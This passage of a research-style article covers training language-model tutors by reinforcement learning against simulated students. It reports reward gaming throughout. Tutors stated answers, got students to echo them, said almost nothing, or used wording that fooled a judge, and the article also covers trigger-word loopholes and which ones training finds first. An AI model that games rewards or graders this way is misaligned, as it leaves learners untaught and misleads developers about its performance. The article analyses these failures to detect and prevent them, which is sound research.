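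When both powers are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Another equation, affine distortion, takes a weighted average of the Bayesian answer and a reference belief, such as the prior. A third, motivated updating, lets the weight depend on how much the person wants to hold on to what they already believed. Suppose the court starts at 0.20 and hears testimony that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty:

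| How the court updates | New belief in guilt |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 |
| Stops halfway between its prior and the Bayesian answer | 0.35 |
| Underweights the evidence ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.33 |
| Underweights its prior ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.67 |

When the prompt included the equation, large models such as GPT-5 shifted their verdicts in the direction the equation predicted, but small models often didn't. The order of the evidence affected all of the models, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule, which gives the same final answer in any order.

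Cheng and colleagues then trained three small models, rewarding each with 1 minus the distance between the model's belief and the equation's answer. On equations with parameter values outside the training range, the models' average error fell by 26.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.18, so its beliefs were still far from the equation's answers. Because the errors are measured against an equation, they don't show how far the models' beliefs are from a person's.

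They then trained small models as persuaders. Those trained on a mixture of simulated courts changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. A varied simulated audience may therefore be useful even before anyone knows which equation fits people best.

The comparison with human decisions used 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions. Cheng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the verdicts in each session and put them in the prompt. For the stronger models, giving these numbers matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than describing the judge in words. Some of that advantage probably comes from estimating the numbers from the verdicts themselves. A verdict also shows only whether the court's belief was above or below a threshold. To fit the same equation to pupils, a developer would need to record what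 each pupil believed before and after explanations of known strength.

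## How a tutor raises the simulated reward without teaching better

If a developer used a simulated student only to grade a finished tutor, many of the grading errors would cancel out, because the simulator would overrate some explanations and underrate others. Fewer would cancel out in training, which reinforces any explanation that scores well, whether because it is good or because the simulator overrates it.

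### Why selection favours simulator error

Suppose a tutor writes 16 explanations of the same point and a developer keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Sixteen is a realistic number, since Macina and colleagues compare 16 dialogues on each problem. Each score is the sum of the explanation's true value, meaning how much it would help real pupils, and the simulator's error. Assume value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread.

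The simulated score is the sum of the two, so its spread is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. In units of the spread of the true value:

$$\text{score of the best} \approx 1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5 \qquad \text{value of the best} \approx \frac{2.5}{2} = 1.25$$

Value and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average a high score is half value and half error.

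Selecting this way is still much better than picking at random, which gives an average true value of 0, but selecting by true value would have given 1.77. Comparing more explanations raises both the score and the true value of the one selected, and widens the gap between them. The best of 256 scores about 4.0 and has a true value of about 2.0. A less accurate simulator also produces higher scores. If the spread of its errors is three times that of the true value, the best of 16 scores about 5.6 but has a true value of only about 0.56.

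Reinforcement learning favours every dialogue that scores above average instead of keeping only one. Half of the advantage is still error, as it is under any rule that selects on the score alone.

Some of the error in the winning explanation's score comes from chance in the simulated student's test answers. Testing that explanation again would remove this error, but it wouldn't help if the simulator gives the explanation too high a score every time.

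The errors described so far have no pattern, so the tutor can't learn to produce overrated explanations. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors like these from systematic ones. Once an output's true quality is fixed, random errors don't depend on its content. Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or the output, such as a particular word, and training can make that property more common.

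Random error in the reward mostly slows learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures the remaining signal as the share of good outputs that earn a reward minus the share of bad outputs that do. As long as this difference is positive, training should move in the right direction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a code-writing model. At error rates of up to 20%, the model's results stayed within about one percentage point of those with clean rewards, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses.

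By the same measure, Llama-3.1-8B gave a very weak signal of 0.05 in Do and colleagues' arithmetic test, because irrelevant feedback corrected its mistakes almost as often as relevant feedback did. These errors also aren't random, so a tutor could learn to exploit them.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

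### EDUARDO: a test that answers can't pass

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* used a penalty to discourage its tutor, TutorRL, from giving away the answer. Macina and colleagues instead changed the test so that stating the answer would no longer raise the score. Their method, EDUARDO, trains tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B as the student. The prompt doesn't ask the student to act confused, so it isn't faking its mistakes.

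Each dialogue goes through five steps:

1. Before the dialogue, the student tries a test problem 16 times, and the share it gets right is the pre-test score.
2. The tutor and the student discuss a different problem with the same structure. The conversation has at most 22 turns, and the tutor doesn't see the official answer.
3. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)" and keeps what the student wrote.
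4. The student tries the test problem 16 more times with only this record to look at, which gives the post-test score.
5. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, checks the conversation against two pass-or-fail conditions, with a majority of three votes deciding each one.

In one pair of problems, the tutor helps the student add up the prime factors of 85,085, which come to 53. The test asks for the same sum for 34,034, which is 50, so remembering 53 does not help.

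One condition is that the tutor must say only correct things and must not leave a student's mistake uncorrected. The other is that the tutor must not give away the solution, either by stating it or by leaving the student only trivial work. A hint that reveals the key step counts as giving away the solution, even if the tutor phrases it as a question.

Writing $\Delta$ for the learning gain, which is normalised when it is positive, the reward is:

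$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \Delta \times \gamma & \text{if both conditions hold and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if both conditions hold and } \Delta \le 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if either condition fails} \end{cases}$$

The factor $\gamma$ lowers the reward when the tutor writes too much. It stays at 1 while the tutor's messages are under 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and its private reasoning is under 512 tokens per turn. If every message were 300 tokens long, $\gamma$ would halve the reward.

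For example, a student who goes from 25% to 55% has a gain of 0.4, and with no discount the tutor earns 0.4. If the tutor reached the same result by handing over the solution, it would get a fixed penalty of −0.2 instead. Oddly, a tutor that obeys both rules but lowers the student's score from 50% to 20% earns −0.3, which is worse than the penalty for breaking a rule. This is probably rare, because the average pre-test score is 28%.

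### Why the student couldn't distinguish teaching from telling

Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one part of the recipe removed at a time to find out what each part does. The last column shows how often an automatic judge of teaching preferred the tutor's next message to a human teacher's in MathDial conversations.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Simulated gain (95% interval) | Answer handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
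|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 (0.20 to 0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new test problem | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's messages | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The simulated gain is nearly the same in every row, but the tutor gives away the solution about twice as often without the two conditions. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought all four versions taught equally well.

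The 13% in the last row isn't a good result, because over a quarter of the tutor's messages in that version reached the student empty and so couldn't give anything away. The tutor had used up its allowance on private reasoning.

The student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. Its weights are frozen, so all it keeps from the lesson is the text it wrote. If that text contains the right steps, it can help the student on the test regardless of where the steps came from. A person can remember a line of algebra very differently after working it out than after copying it.

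Hiding the tutor's messages therefore removed the benefit of handing over the answer but added no penalty for it. When dialogues with and without handovers earn the same reward, training doesn't discourage handovers. The two conditions do discourage them, without the careful balancing that TutorRL's penalty needs, because handing over the answer no longer raises the gain that a penalty would have to outweigh.

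Much of the gain may not come from the tutor. On the same test, TutorRL's 7-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues and still achieved a gain of 0.13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it away in 5% and achieved 0.21. Macina and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the student's own attempts and call simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors.

### What the trained tutor stopped doing

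The reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's behaviour show which techniques it favours. In the largest tutor, asking the student to justify an answer rose from 9% of moves to 22%, guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%, and explaining fell from 19% to 4%. These changes make sense when the reward depends on what the student writes.

The tutor stopped asking the student to work independently. Teachers gradually withdraw help so that pupils can manage without it, and the benefit appears over several problems. But each training dialogue covers only one problem and the test follows immediately, so the reward doesn't include any later benefit. A turn spent on independent work also replaces a guiding question that could raise the test score.

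Training removed a useful part of teaching that the reward didn't measure. The result is similar to that of stating the answer, though this isn't a trick in the same sense. A longer course of simulated lessons might bring that part back, but Adak and colleagues point out that delayed outcomes, while closer to real learning, are noisy and depend more on the simulator.

### How EDUARDO did on other tests

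Macina and colleagues also used benchmarks with judges that were not used in training. The table shows how often the automatic judge preferred the tutor's message to a human teacher's, before and after training, in two collections of tutoring conversations.

| Size of tutor | MathDial | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 72% |
| 9 billion | 38% → 82% | 57% → 78% |
| 14 billion | 70% → 71% | 66% → 67% |
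| 27 billion | 82% → 89% | 84% → 82% |

The smaller tutors improved most, but they also had trouble finishing replies before training. In the full dialogues, 70% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's messages were empty when they reached the student, so some of its improvement may come from learning to finish them.

On MathTutorBench, which combines understanding of students' mistakes with teaching quality, the largest EDUARDO tutor scored 0.79, against 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On TutorMoments, which continues real tutoring sessions with a different simulated student, it scored 0.96 for giving suitable support, against 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8. On rigour, it scored 0.44 and Opus 0.48. When every model's prompt described what the benchmark rewards, the rigour scores were 0.67 for EDUARDO and 0.92 for Opus. EDUARDO used far less private reasoning than its competitors with and without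 this description, though its reward partly encourages this.

These results make it unlikely that the tutor learned only how to score well with Llama-3.1-8B. But language models supplied both the scores and the simulated student, and none of the tests measured whether a person learned anything. The comparison of recipes also covers only one model size, with one training run and one saved version per recipe. Another run could change the handover rates, although the difference between 31% and 61% seems unlikely to be luck alone.

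### Other ways to earn the reward

Reward exploitation takes several forms, depending on how the developer computes the reward.

| What the tutor does | Why the simulated reward rises |
|---|---|
| States the answer | The student copies it into the test |
| Gets the student to repeat the answer | The answer now counts as the student's own work |
| Says almost nothing | The student improves by working alone, and the tutor gets the credit |
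| Asks a much easier question | The next reply is more likely to be right |
| Expresses doubt or keeps repeating itself | The student gives way without a reason |
| Uses wording that fools a judge | The judge approves a reply that teaches nothing |

Macina and colleagues saw the second and the third during development. They call the second "answer-echo laundering", and it is a direct response to hiding the tutor's messages. Their correctness check now also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates the student's words or makes no attempt to teach. They designed the length discount so that a tutor could not dilute the penalty for a long lecture by adding short filler messages.

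To check whether the tutor was raising the reward without teaching better, the researchers read conversations and had a separate judge score how much of the work the student did independently. The reward alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

Judges can be easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to reply "Thought process:" and almost nothing else, because its judge accepted this as a correct answer. By the end, 94% of its outputs took this form. In EDUARDO, the student must also improve, so a meaningless message couldn't earn much more than the gain the student makes without help.

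A tutor may also adapt to one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found this in AI agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the user's replies varied little, the agent's reward rose faster and further. But when a different model played the user, the agent's performance rose at first and then fell. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users who agree with a model's errors can lead to the same problem.

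The choice of simulator also affected Yang and colleagues' chess tutor. People rated the version trained with StudentSim as the student above the one trained with GPT-5.4, but the ratings don't show what the GPT-5.4-trained version had learned to exploit.

If the reward measures activity instead of learning, a tutor could also raise it by keeping students busy without teaching them more. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *MC-CPO*, examined records from two online learning platforms. In 26.5% of interactions on one platform and 3.1% on the other, students were actively engaged but had no estimated gain in mastery. A reward for engagement would count all of these interactions as successes. The figures don't show that any tutor exploited such a reward, and some of the interactions may have been useful practice.

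### What a wrong sampling assumption should lead to

No published experiment seems to have trained the same tutor against simulated students with different sampling assumptions. The failures described here are therefore predictions, based on how people interpret examples and on what the reward would favour.

One likely failure is that the tutor's examples are true but misleading. Suppose a tutor teaches that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and shows three right-angled triangles, because the sums are easy. The pupil initially thinks the rule is equally likely to cover all triangles or only right-angled ones. A quarter of the triangles in the textbook are right-angled.

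A pupil who assumes strong sampling treats the three triangles as random draws from everything that obeys the rule. Each triangle multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by 4, so belief in the general rule falls from 0.50 to 1/65, or about 0.02. A weak-sampling simulator stays at 0.50, so it gives the tutor a belief gain of zero for a lesson that has badly misled the pupil.

Training wouldn't necessarily settle on these examples. One triangle without a right angle would raise the simulator's belief to 1, so the tutor would choose it if it carried no penalty. As in the earlier example with categories A and B, something else has to favour the misleading choice, such as a penalty or a test that fails to distinguish the two rules. If the test shows another right-angled triangle, a student who believes either rule gets full marks. EDUARDO's test problems keep the structure of the tutored problem,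 so they could miss this kind of error. Its correctness check could miss it too, because every example is true.

Omissions should cause similar trouble. Suppose a method has an exception that the tutor doesn't mention. The pupil initially gives the exception a probability of 0.5, and expects a good teacher to mention it nine times out of ten if it exists. After hearing nothing about it, the pupil should believe:

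$$P(\text{exception} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.09$$

If a simulator doesn't update its estimate when the tutor leaves out the exception, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the omission appears harmless. If longer explanations are penalized, the tutor may even get a higher reward by leaving the exception out.

A tutor would learn to explain too little if the simulated student inferred more from its silence than some pupils do. Suppose a rule has no exceptions and the tutor doesn't mention this. The simulated student infers it from the silence, so the tutor earns a high reward, but a pupil who infers nothing from silence remains unsure.

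A frozen simulator's trust in the tutor also doesn't change from one lesson to the next. Every dialogue starts with the same copy, so an example that misled it once will work just as well again. People may become more cautious after being misled. The pupil in the earlier example lowered the probability that the tutor was helpful from 1/2 to 1/3 on discovering that the tutor had given a misleading example. Two more such discoveries would lower it to 1/9.

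A pupil who trusts the tutor so little would also learn less from its good examples. If this is right, a misleading tutor would do worse with people over several lessons, and a test after one lesson wouldn't show it.

### Which errors training finds

A simulator can have a serious flaw that never affects the tutor. Egashira and colleagues studied what determines whether a flaw has an effect by training models to add and subtract decimals. They altered the checker to accept any answer containing a certain word, even if the arithmetic was wrong.

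When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and then mostly did the sum properly, but when the word was "python", it began writing computer code and inventing the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 86% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

Egashira and colleagues explain this by whether outputs with the word are better or worse than average when marked correctly. Writing $A^*(y)$ for how far output $y$ is above or below average on the true reward, and $S_t$ for the outputs that contain the trigger $t$:

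$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

If a common trigger has a positive $C$, the model usually stops improving too early. If $C$ is negative, the model's performance can collapse. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ tend to disappear before they do damage.

A tutor might raise the simulated reward by asking "Are you sure?". If it usually asks this alongside a useful explanation, rewarding the question may leave a decent tutor that stops improving. Training could remove the teaching altogether if the tutor usually asks the question instead of explaining.

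Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first when another language model judged its answers. For each flaw they calculated its exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is how often the untrained model produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Twelve of the 36 main runs led to exploitation. The first flaw to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

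In tutoring, this would mean that a simulator's worst flaw isn't always the most urgent one. With 256 dialogues per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 70% of the time has an exposure of 3.6, compared with 0.02 for a trick that works 95% of the time but appears only once in 10,000 dialogues.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Few honest attempts at these problems succeed, so an undeserved reward stands out from the others in its group and has a larger effect on training. Developers of tutors often choose hard problems to leave the student room to improve. Without help, EDUARDO's student solves only 29% of the problems it discusses.

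Lyu and colleagues first had to train the model on examples of the flaws. Before that, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns. Most of the patterns were odd strings, such as a single bracket, that a model would rarely produce by itself. A tutor's tricks, by contrast, include stating answers and expressing doubt, which models do all the time, so these flaws probably appear often from the start.

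Blocking one trick may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues stopped the judge from accepting the pattern that had taken over before. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then another pattern took over.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems. They found that how soon exploitation became common depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate, as well as the starting rate. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' result, because they compared flaws under a single training procedure. A simulator that seemed safe in one training run could therefore fail in another.

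Other errors stay harmless because the model can't cause them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied a programming benchmark whose tests accept some wrong programs. It reported that this inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on other problems, and that the errors didn't grow over 800 steps. A simulated student that passes an easy test whatever the tutor says would be similar, because all the tutor's dialogues would get the same score.

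Models don't exploit every flaw they could. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. The models being trained learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never exploited the other two. None of this work trained tutors, and most of the studies in their review used maths problems and models from the Qwen family.

The omissions predicted above are harder to classify, because leaving out an exception doesn't earn the tutor undeserved reward. The simulator only fails to penalise it, as EDUARDO's student failed to penalise handing over answers. The tutor would then keep whatever habit of omission it had before training. If the reward also included a penalty for length, omission would raise it. EDUARDO's length discount starts only at 150 tokens per message, so a short warning there would usually not lower the reward, but it wouldn't raise it either.

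## Testing simulator-trained tutors on other simulators and on people

A tutor that has learned to exploit its simulated student will keep scoring well with that student. To find out whether the tutor can teach, a developer has to test it on something not used in its training. The table lists four such tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
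| Another simulator of the same kind | Tricks that depend on the quirks of one trained copy | Anything that every simulator of this kind gets wrong |
| Several simulators built on different assumptions | Choices that pay off only under one assumption, such as weak sampling | Mistakes common to all the assumptions |
| Ratings by experts | False statements, answer handover, unsuitable tone | Explanations that look good to an expert but don't help a beginner |
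| Learning or belief change in real people | Failure to help these people with whatever the test covers | Harm that appears later, or in beliefs nobody asked about |

### What a second simulator can catch

In the earlier calculation, the best of 16 explanations scored about 2.5 on average, half of it true value and half simulator error. A second simulator with unrelated errors would give the same explanation about 1.25 on average, and the drop would equal the error in the first score. If the second simulator had identical errors, it would give the explanation 2.5 again, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

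Most pairs of simulators probably fall somewhere in between. If half of the error's variance is common to both, the second simulator's average score is:

$$1.25 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.25 \approx 1.9$$

The developer would see the score fall and might take 1.9 for the true figure, but it is still 50% too high. Adding ten more simulators with the same error wouldn't lower it further.

*EVOL* (2026) includes such a test of software that recommends a path through learning material. The simulated student was a neural network that predicts from past answers whether a student will get the next one right. The researchers kept each trained recommender fixed and ran it on four new versions of the network, trained with different random seeds and on different parts of the data. The new versions predicted answers about as well as the original, but their estimates of how each student's mastery changed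 had a correlation of only 0.62. All the recommenders did worse on the new versions, some by much more than others.

Even a recommender trained on a reasonably accurate simulator can depend on details that another equally accurate simulator doesn't share. But all five networks had the same design and settings. If that design misrepresents how people learn, comparing the networks would not reveal the error.

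### One tutor, three simulated students

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a maths tutor on simulated students from different research groups. Their own simulated student tracks which ideas it has mastered and has a profile of five traits, such as perseverance and attention. It chooses an action, such as asking for help, before it writes a message. The reward comes from another language model rather than from the simulated student's answers. This model reads the whole dialogue and scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer and getting the student to reflect.

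After training, they also ran the tutor with the student simulators from two earlier projects, MathDial and SocraticLM. Scores are out of 100.

| Simulated student | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |
| The one used in training | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |

The gain with SocraticLM's student was even larger than with the student used in training, so the tutor hadn't merely adapted to that student. But the test was fairly easy. The scores in the last row match those from the judge that supplied the reward, so the same judge probably scored all three rows. One of the eight qualities, getting the student to reflect and summing up the method at the end, accounts for 42% to 49% of each gain. A tutor can learn to do these things with almost any student, so changing the student tests very little of what it learned.

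The three simulated students may also all make too few mistakes. They gave a wrong answer in only 2.2% to 4.5% of their turns and showed a misconception in fewer than 2%. Pupils who need a tutor probably make mistakes more often. If the tutor handled wrong answers badly, its scores would hardly drop with any of the three.

Changing the judge was more informative. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the tutor 69.1 before training and 84.2 after, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge used in training. The two judges aren't fully independent, though, because the training judge learned from labels written by Gemini-3-Pro. The training judge ranked the tutor slightly above GPT-5.1, while Gemini-3.1-Pro ranked it slightly below.

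Experienced teachers then compared pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor had written them. They preferred the trained tutor to its untrained version in 64% of comparisons and the untrained version in 31%. Against GPT-5.1, the trained tutor won 38% and lost 52%. The teachers clearly thought training had improved the dialogues, but the judge that supplied the reward seems to have overrated the result. The student in these dialogues was also simulated, and Chang, Zhang and colleagues leave testing whether real students learn more to future work.

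### Simulators that disagree on purpose

A developer can also choose simulators for their different assumptions. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed a way to do this in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), because new ways of teaching often turn out to be no better than the old ones, and experiments to find this out are expensive. The matrix has a row for each way of teaching and a column for each model of how students learn. The developer simulates every combination and looks for a row that does well in every column.

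The earlier example with categories A and B is a small matrix of this kind, with the three sampling assumptions as its columns. When showing 3 carried a penalty of 0.6, showing 1 was the best choice under weak sampling and showing 3 was the best choice under the other two. The developer can't tell from the matrix which assumption describes real pupils, but can see that the best choice depends on it, which a single simulator would have hidden.

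Agreement across the columns can still mislead. All three learners remember every example and calculate perfectly, so a lesson that would overload a pupil's memory could score best in every column. A matrix whose columns differed only in their sampling assumptions would also have missed that small numbers helped Ross and Andreas's participants.

Before language models, teaching policies learned by computers had mixed results with real students. Most of these policies chose the order of lessons or exercises. More than half of the studies of such policies found a significant benefit, and the policies did best when researchers used theories of learning to limit the choices.

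Mandel, Liu and colleagues report one of the successes in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*. They used existing player data to compare ways of ordering the concepts in a game, then tested the best ones with 2,000 real students. The adaptive policy did significantly better than a random order and one chosen by experts, and raised their measure of achievement by 32%. This kind of comparison works when the records contain the choices the new policy will make. A language-model tutor writes sentences that no earlier pupil has read, so researchers can't use old records to score them in the same way.

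### What the chess players rated

The best evidence that a more realistic simulated student produces a better tutor comes from Yang and colleagues' chess experiment. They compared three tutors built from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One had no reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one trained with StudentSim, their simulator based on real players' records. Eight competitive players, who didn't know which tutor was which, gave 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions. An explanation counted as accurate if it had no seriously misleading error. The last column covers only the three strongest players, who gave 30 of the 74 sets.

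| Tutor | Accurate | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Personalisation (1 to 5) | Accurate, strongest raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 | 56.7% |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 | 93.3% |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on every measure. It would be natural to conclude that StudentSim was the better student to train against, but its reward also had two parts that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. One of them estimates the probability of six kinds of error about the board, such as naming the wrong square or inventing a piece. With $p_i$ for these probabilities and $w_i$ for weights that add up to one, it multiplies the reward by:

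$$\exp\!\left(-3 \sum_i w_i p_i\right)$$

If every probability is 0.5, a positive reward shrinks to 22% of its size. With GPT-5.4 as the student, a false statement lowered the tutor's reward only if it led to a worse move. The difference in accuracy could therefore come entirely from this extra part of the reward.

The personalisation ratings have the same problem. The other extra part rewards a chosen teaching style, which Yang and colleagues set to Socratic (teaching by asking questions). The players rated how well each explanation suited a student who leans towards Socratic teaching. The StudentSim tutor had a much smaller lead, 3.31 to 3.08, on quality of guidance, which neither extra part directly targets.

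Yang and colleagues attribute all of this to the simulator because both extra parts work by reading its internal activity, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That access is a practical advantage, but they trained the error detector with labels from GPT-5.4 and a rule-based chess program, and a developer could use that program to check explanations whichever model simulated the student. Training two more tutors would separate the simulator's effect from that of the extra parts: one with StudentSim but neither extra part, and one with GPT-5.4 and an independent board checker.

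The error penalty also brings negative rewards closer to zero, because it multiplies them by 0.22. The reward is negative when the simulated student's new move is worse than the original, so a tutor that led the student to a worse move would lose less if it had also misdescribed the board.

The ratings are too few to show that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate. Of 74 ratings, 56 were favourable without reinforcement learning and 53 were favourable after training with GPT-5.4. Several players often rated the same explanation, so the 74 ratings also provide less information than ratings of 74 different explanations would. The tutor trained with StudentSim received 67 favourable ratings. Its lead over the other two is harder to attribute to chance, and it was even wider among the strongest players.

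Training lasted only 20 steps. In the biased-judge experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the models took at least 68 steps to start exploiting a bias, so a longer run against either simulated student could produce a worse tutor than the one these players saw.

No human learners took part in the experiment, but a test with them wouldn't be hard to arrange. Club players could return to positions where they had made a mistake, read one tutor's guidance and choose a move again. They could then play new positions that call for the same idea. Stockfish could score their moves as it scored the simulated student's.

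### Trials with human learners

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what people learned from a language model trained by reinforcement learning with simulated students. The closest is the trial in *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), with 359 Dutch high-school students. Chang, Hogan and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, rather than the tutor itself. The router chooses which of 20 sets of teaching instructions the tutor should follow for a given subject and topic.

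The researchers first trained the router with three simulated students: one motivated, one mediocre and one unmotivated. A language model scored each conversation on 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student's answers were mostly correct. In simulation, the fully trained router scored 0.694, while two fixed sets of instructions scored about 0.64 and 0.65. For the trial, the researchers used a router with less training in simulation and updated it daily on real conversations.

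In March and April 2026, they randomly assigned students to the router or to the company's usual instructions, and analysed 656 conversations.

| Measure | Usual instructions | Router | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's score for the conversation | 0.569 | 0.565 | No |
| Conversations followed by practice exercises | 19.6% | 20.8% | No |
| Accuracy on those exercises | 71.4% | 75.3% in normal use, 64.3% when exploring | No |

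("Exploring" means that the router sometimes picked instructions at random, favouring those it rated highly, to collect more varied data.)

The advantage from simulation had disappeared. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and only about a fifth of conversations led to any exercises, so the accuracy figures cover few students. It is only a partial test of training on simulated students, because the router also learned from real students during the trial. The router's reward was a model's assessment of the conversation, not a measure of learning. The assessment was also flawed, because the researchers weighted each question by how well it matched human ratings of 138 conversations, and this gave "shows curiosity" a negative weight.

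In simulation, the router had come to favour the "Feynman" instructions, which ask the student to explain the topic to the tutor. After updates from real conversations, it moved to "Coach", which gives supportive, step-by-step help. With real students, Coach scored 0.622 and Feynman 0.558. These scores are hard to compare because the router chose when to use each set of instructions and used Coach in only 45 conversations. Still, it's plausible that simulated students explain a topic more readily than real students do.

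Chang, Hogan and colleagues had tried to prevent this sort of mismatch by adjusting the simulated scores until their distribution resembled the real one. But the adjustment kept the scores in the same order, so a Feynman conversation that scored higher than a Coach conversation beforehand still scored higher afterwards.

Adak and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from a five-month trial in high schools. Students whose exercise difficulty was chosen by reinforcement learning did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who followed a fixed sequence. Exam performance is a much stronger outcome measure than a rating. However, the system learned how to order practice rather than how to explain material, and their account doesn't mention simulated students.

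*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) compares simulated and classroom results for a tutoring system. The simulation accurately predicted results for simple question-and-answer chats but underestimated how well quizzes would match the material. It overestimated how well tutoring would work, because an average score hid the difficulties of students who knew less. These students are the most likely to need a tutor, so a trial should report their results separately.

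### Checking the simulator against people during training

Developers don't have to wait for a finished tutor before they involve people. They can check the simulator's predictions at several points in training, on the explanations the tutor is writing at the time:

1. Before training, collect a few dozen of the tutor's explanations. Add some from good teachers and some that are deliberately bad, such as a bare "Are you sure?".
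2. Recruit people like the intended pupils and measure what they believe. Ask about the likely mistakes as well as the truth.
3. Give each person one explanation at random, along with a true statement of how the tutor selected its examples. Then measure their beliefs again and set a new problem.
4. Give the simulator the same starting beliefs, statement and explanation, and record its predictions before looking at the human results.
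5. Repeat this during training with the tutor's new explanations, including those with the highest rewards.

The statement in step 3 matters because people who are told nothing will make their own assumptions about how the examples were chosen. A second group could receive random examples and be told that they are random, to check that the simulator's beliefs shift as people's do.

The main quantity to watch is the gap between the simulator's average belief gain and people's:

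$$\text{gap} = \text{simulated belief gain} - \text{human belief gain}$$

Suppose three rounds of measurement gave these results:

| Stage of training | Simulated belief gain | Human belief gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Step 100 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Step 200 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

At step 100 the gap has more than doubled, but people are learning more than before. Some widening is normal when training selects explanations by a noisy score, so the developer should refit the simulator to the new human data and continue training. By step 200, people are learning less than they did at step 100, so the developer should stop training and return to the earlier version of the tutor.

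A small average gap between the simulator's predictions and human results can hide errors that mislead the tutor. If the simulator overrates bad explanations more than good ones, the tutor can learn to favor bad explanations. Overrating every explanation by 0.2 does not affect training that compares explanations with one another, because their ranking stays the same. The developer should therefore also compare predictions with human results for each type of explanation. *Student Development Agent* (2025) recommends standard measures, such as the average size of the error, and repeated simulations to see how much the predictions vary.

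*ParaStudent* (2025) makes a similar comparison for feedback from an AI tutor, measuring how closely simulated students' engagement with the feedback matches that of real students on problems outside the simulator's training data. On one measure of engagement, the best simulator trained for the task had an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. The paper also tests whether the simulator can distinguish cases where real students engaged a lot from cases where they engaged little, which is closer to what a reward signal has to do.

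Checking a simulator once before training isn't enough, because the tutor's explanations change during training. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) compared a simulator's predictions for a new recommendation policy with data from 500,000 real users after the policy launched, and the predictions matched the data fairly well. But the researchers expect this only when the new policy isn't radically different from the ones that produced the simulator's training data. Reinforcement learning can move a tutor further from its simulator's training data with every update.

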